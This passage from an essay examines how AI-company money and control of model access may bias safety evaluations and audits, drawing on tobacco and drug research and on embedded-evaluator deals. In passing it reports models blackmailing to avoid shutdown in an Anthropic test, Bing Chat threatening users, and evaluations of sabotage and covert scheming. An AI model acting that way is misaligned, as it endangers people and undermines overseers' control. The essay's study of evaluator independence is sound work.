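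The figures support only part of that argument. Berger's $40 billion projection covers all of American philanthropy, not AI safety alone, and it depends on listings that had not yet taken place. Redwood already has its grant, so the projection is little evidence of where its current money came from. But the concern about future funding is reasonable. If a donor owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away 5% of their value each year, a halving of the share price would cut annual donations from $500 million to $250 million. An organisation that relies on this donor would lose funding whenever the share price fell, even if the donor never interfered with its work.

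Not every evaluator has a strong reason to protect the company. One critical report will rarely halve its share price, and a donor who supports safety research may want the criticism. The incentive is stronger when many organisations depend on the same few companies, because a finding that threatened the whole industry would also threaten most of their funding.

A stock market listing could eventually weaken the link. Employees often cannot easily sell shares in a private company, so their donations depend on its success for years. Once the shares trade publicly and any restrictions on selling end, donors can move the money into other investments. KSL reported that Anthropic was planning to list in late November 2026. Whether a listing makes safety organisations more independent will depend partly on whether the donors sell.

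METR avoids some of this exposure by refusing employees' donations. But this rule does not by itself cover former employees or outside investors, who can own just as many shares. METR also accepts money from several pooled funds, which combine money from many donors and make it harder to trace where a grant came from.

Coefficient has a different safeguard, adopted when it was called Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Partner With Us*, staff who investigate possible grants must keep a list of their financial interests and close relationships, including previous employers, partners and friends, and update it at least once a year. The list can reveal that an employee is assessing a grant to a friend's organisation, but it does not address the possibility that the foundation's donors will have less to give if AI companies lose value.

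## What the evidence implies for research paid for by AI developers

Most evidence on the funding effect comes from studies that judge a product, such as trials of a drug or reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Some AI safety research also judges a product, by assessing whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The evidence applies less directly to research that develops techniques for making models safer.

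### Developing techniques and judging models

A developer that pays for a new way to detect deception by its models usually wants a method that works, because the developer may have to rely on it. Similarly, a car maker has less reason to want a favorable result from research into better brakes than from a study of whether its current cars are safe. Outsiders can also test a published method on other models.

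But companies can benefit from exaggerating how well their remedies work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that a company can publish the fixes that worked and withhold the failures. They discuss a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech was rising and then falling on all platforms at the time, so the bans may have contributed little to the decline. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed.

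Research on a technique becomes a judgment about a model when the developer uses it to justify a release. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage in a sponsored test. Engineers can still use the monitor if the true figure is 85%. But if the company cites the 95% to justify releasing a model, it matters a great deal whether the test used attempts that were easy to catch.

### Choosing questions and researchers

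AI safety researchers may neglect some questions even without pressure from a sponsor. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics. Respondents agreed that studying people would produce useful evidence about AI's harms, but lack of time, money and participants often stopped them. Those with technical backgrounds also tended to value such studies less. Developers add to this imbalance when they pay in model credits instead of money, though they did not necessarily cause it.

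A company can also limit what researchers study by withholding data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is giving four outside laboratories data on teenage users, but the laboratories can't ask for the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The data given to the four laboratories can't show that this content did harm.

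Meta had chosen its outside researchers selectively before. For a study of the 2020 US election, it worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. They could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AI developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer can therefore practise industrial selection without paying anyone, even if it also has good security reasons for vetting people.

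### Designing tests and reporting results

AI evaluators have more freedom in designing a test than most people who run drug trials, because the science is less settled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the settings tested. In Murrie's experiment, the forensic experts' bias was larger on the test that relied more on judgment, so a funder's influence may also be larger where evaluators have few fixed rules.

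Evaluators choose, among other things, how hard to look for misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of attempts to provoke it. An evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no misbehavior, while one who tries 100 times has less than a 1% chance. Both can honestly report what they saw. A developer defending a model can therefore benefit from a weak search, much as a drinks company can benefit from an inconclusive study.

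A developer can weaken an investigation by limiting how long it lasts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, though the company had initially allowed only two. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

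The choice of statistical rule can also determine whether a result counts as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast a Meta study of well-being, which counted benefits as significant at p < 0.1, with a later study of how leaving Facebook affected voting. The later study found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with p = 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the earlier study's threshold. This contrast is weak evidence that Meta chose each rule to suit itself, because the studies appeared 14 years apart and correcting for many outcomes is good practice.

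The company can also change the product during the test. While outside academics were studying the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reviewers did not know about when they assessed the papers. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a model with safeguards that are missing from the versions its customers or its own staff will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors check whether the system they tested matches the one in use.

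After testing, the developer may control what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies need some protection, but the details they regard as trade secrets can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risks.

Developers can also say nothing about a problem. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report explaining what went wrong.

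### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Abdalla and Abdalla, compares large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. Casper and colleagues quote its thought experiment, in which more than 10,000 researchers attend the world's largest health policy conference. Tobacco's harms are one of many topics, and tobacco companies have funded much of the conference and many of the speakers. The passage alludes to the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money or awards from them.

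These ties are conflicts of interest, but their number does not show whether they affected anyone's findings. Computer scientists have ordinary reasons to work for software companies, which build much of the software, whereas cancer researchers had no comparable reason to work for cigarette makers.

Such widespread ties make the funding effect harder to measure, as they did in the reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. If nearly all AI researchers have ties to developers, a comparison by funder could show no difference even if the whole field were biased in the same direction.

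Bak-Coleman and colleagues add the stronger argument that technology companies control the data as well as much of the money. Tobacco companies could hide their own animal studies, but they could not stop a university from following smokers and counting deaths. Outsiders have no equivalent way to study an unreleased AI model. The argument is weaker for models already on sale, which anyone can test to some extent, and weaker still for those that anyone can download.

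They also compare Meta's $43.8 billion research and development budget in 2024 with the $267 million the US government spent on misinformation research over four years. This exaggerates the imbalance, because most of Meta's budget presumably goes toward building products.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite counts from medicine, tobacco and soft drinks as evidence that funding affects conclusions. Their evidence about technology companies consists mainly of individual studies, leaked documents and staff accounts. This evidence supports the claim that companies have the means and motive to influence research, but it does not measure how much more favourable sponsored research is.

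### Reasons the older evidence may not transfer

An AI developer may benefit from a finding that its product is dangerous, whereas a drug company almost never does. A frightening result can make a model seem powerful, attract investors or strengthen the case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models in a test scenario used blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most press coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options until they got it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that such evaluations were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

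Research paid for by AI developers can still be biased, but the direction of the bias is harder to predict because alarming conclusions do not always hurt the developer. A warning that AI in general may become dangerous does a developer little harm and may help it, while a finding that the model it plans to sell next month evades its safeguards could delay the release. The evidence from drug and tobacco research therefore applies better to specific findings about a company's own product than to general warnings. Researchers who count favourable conclusions should count the two separately.

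A second objection is that some research needs the most advanced models, and only their developers can supply them. That is true, and it justifies cooperating with developers over access, but it doesn't justify letting them control who gets access or what those researchers publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure facilities where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking it away, with an independent board deciding who may enter. Leaks would still be possible, and developers would have to trust the board with valuable information. But the US Census Bureau already gives researchers access to confidential data through facilities of this kind.

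Refusing developers' money may also mean less research. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too small and unpredictable to sustain independent assessment. This is a good reason to accept the money for work on techniques, because other researchers can test a technique and discard it if it does not work.

Whether a lenient evaluation of a model is better than none depends partly on whether readers know how lenient the evaluator is. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are unsafe, and every evaluator clears all 80 safe ones. A strict evaluator also clears 4 of the unsafe models, so about 5% of the models it clears are unsafe. A lenient one clears 16 of them, so about 17% are unsafe. If readers know the evaluator is lenient, its evaluations are still better than none, since they stop four unsafe models. But readers who mistake it for the strict one will think a cleared model is less than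 a third as likely to be unsafe as it is, and may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Other funders have leanings too. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say the AI safety field's views have become too uniform because of its ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks. A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe may choose researchers who agree, just as a company may choose researchers who are less worried. A government may not want to hold back an industry that is driving its economy.

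These funders aren't neutral, but they lack some of the control that developers have. A foundation can stop paying for research, but it can't withdraw the model that the researchers are testing or redact their report as confidential. When funders have different leanings, readers can also compare the results of the research they fund. If teams paid by a developer, a foundation worried about AI and a government all find the same flaw, one funder's preferences probably don't explain the finding.

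### Rules for auditors' independence

Brundage and colleagues think an independent audit of a leading developer would require auditors to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between an auditor and a developer in either direction. Without that period, an auditor who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason not to annoy it, and a former employee of a developer may end up judging their own work.

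Standard contracts would stop a developer from looking for the auditor who accepts the weakest terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed a baseline for these contracts, AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues summarise it, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the assessment, limits on access and constraints on publication. With this information, readers could tell when an evaluator found nothing because it could not look. But disclosure would not widen a narrow assessment or remove a developer's right to block publication.

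Share ownership is another difficulty. Former employees of a private AI company who want to become auditors may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Auditors may also own a small part of a developer through a stock market fund. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules from other industries for these indirect holdings.

A revenue threshold limits the share of an auditor's income that can come from one customer, so that the auditor can afford to lose that customer. This limit is hard to meet when there are few customers. Suppose the threshold is 15% and an auditor's only income comes from five developers who pay equal fees. Each provides 20%, so all five exceed the threshold. If the fees were unequal, the largest customer would provide more than 20%. To comply, the auditor would need at least seven customers who pay equal fees, or income from other sources equal to at least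 a third of the five developers' fees.

Brundage and colleagues note that auditors could stay below a threshold more easily by serving other AI companies or doing work other than auditing. But doing other work can create a new conflict of interest if the auditor sells consulting to the companies it audits, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. A threshold for each customer also does not limit dependence on the industry as a whole. An auditor with ten equal customers gets only 10% of its income from each, but would lose all of it if AI companies stopped wanting audits.

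The paper therefore calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set up with its members' money. This would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but the members could still share an interest in lenient assessments, as the tobacco companies behind the Center for Indoor Air Research did. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, would give companies no board seats and prevent any one funder from becoming indispensable. Companies would then have less control of the fund, but it would still depend on their money.

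Six of the paper's many authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which developers invite to assess their models. Evaluators would benefit from rules that require more audits, but they would also be subject to the restrictions on shares, jobs and income. The paper recommends that an outside body oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary, which would not obviously make their work easier.

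### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both endorsed the evaluators' freedom to publish, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Later that month, Anthropic agreed to the relatively strong terms for METR.

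Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded staff cannot share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets and may also separate the evaluators from colleagues with a stake in METR's relationship with Anthropic. But it leaves fewer people at METR able to check the embedded team's reasoning.

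Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A firm as large as Accenture could easily satisfy a revenue threshold, because one client's audit fees would be a tiny share of its income, but an unwelcome finding could damage a business partnership worth far more than those fees. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this work. The letter may serve the interests of evaluators who compete with Accenture, but a rule against such ties would cover a conflict that a revenue threshold misses.

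OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table summarises the terms described in Mother Jones and in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
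| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help fix problems in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

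Goodfire mostly develops safety techniques, so its closeness to OpenAI matters less than it would for an evaluator judging whether a model is safe. But OpenAI describes all four as independent assessors, and a reader could mistake Goodfire's help with training for an outside assessment of the trained model.

Apollo has useful protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms are much better than the contract that blocked Betty Dong's thyroid study, although an employee's account of a serious problem could still remain private.

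The main weakness is the limit on what the assessors can examine. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the access falls well short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. The lawsuit is a reason to check this criticism, but the published terms support it. OpenAI could still use these short projects as a first step towards broader access.

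Embedded evaluators also rely on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if other employees believe their former colleagues, they may tell evaluators less, even if the company never asks them to.

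All these arrangements are voluntary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that embedding evaluators on those companies' terms could narrow the purpose of evaluation to what developers find useful. An evaluator that helps a developer fix its monitoring system does valuable work, but the public also needs someone who can conclude that the system is too weak and say so.

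### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could test for a funding effect by asking several teams to answer the same question about the same model with different funders. For example, each team could estimate how often a model sabotages a programming task when it appears that nobody is watching. A body with no stake in the answer would choose the question and give every team the same fee, time and access. It would divide the teams into three groups:

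| Group | Who chooses the teams | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's money only | A lottery | The developer |
| Independent | A lottery | An independent fund |

Comparing the two groups chosen by lottery would show whether a team's judgment changes when the developer pays. Comparing the two groups that the developer pays would show the effect of letting it choose the researchers. If 80% of the teams the developer chose considered the model safe, compared with 70% of the teams it paid but did not choose and 60% of the independent teams, selection and payment would each account for 10 percentage points of the difference.

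The teams would register their plans before seeing the model. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, already uses pre-registration to reveal any later change of aim. But registration would not help if the developer had already run the tests and agreed to take part only because it liked the results. The organisers should therefore choose the question without telling the developer, and check that every team receives the same version of the model.

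Each team would report a number, such as the rate of sabotage, and write a conclusion. People who did not know who funded the team would then judge whether the conclusion was favourable. This would separate a funder's influence on the measurements from its influence on the wording. Comparing results by funder cannot show which teams are wrong, so the organisers could also train a known flaw into some of the models to check the teams' findings against.

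The main practical problem is finding enough teams. Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% would usually take about 80 teams in each group. With numerical scores, about 32 teams in each of the two lottery groups would be enough to detect a gap of 0.7 standard deviations, which is in the middle of the range that Murrie found among forensic experts. If each team instead tested two similar models, one for the developer and one for the independent fund, about 16 teams in total might be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a team's two scores. However, these teams might guess the purpose of the study, and the teams chosen by the developer would still have to form a separate group.

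A single paid task would also create less dependence than a contract that an evaluator needs to renew. The experiment therefore couldn't rule out an effect of years of dependence on judgment, even if it found no difference between the lottery groups. But if one short job did produce a difference, developers and evaluators would have good reason to expect at least as much bias in a longer relationship.
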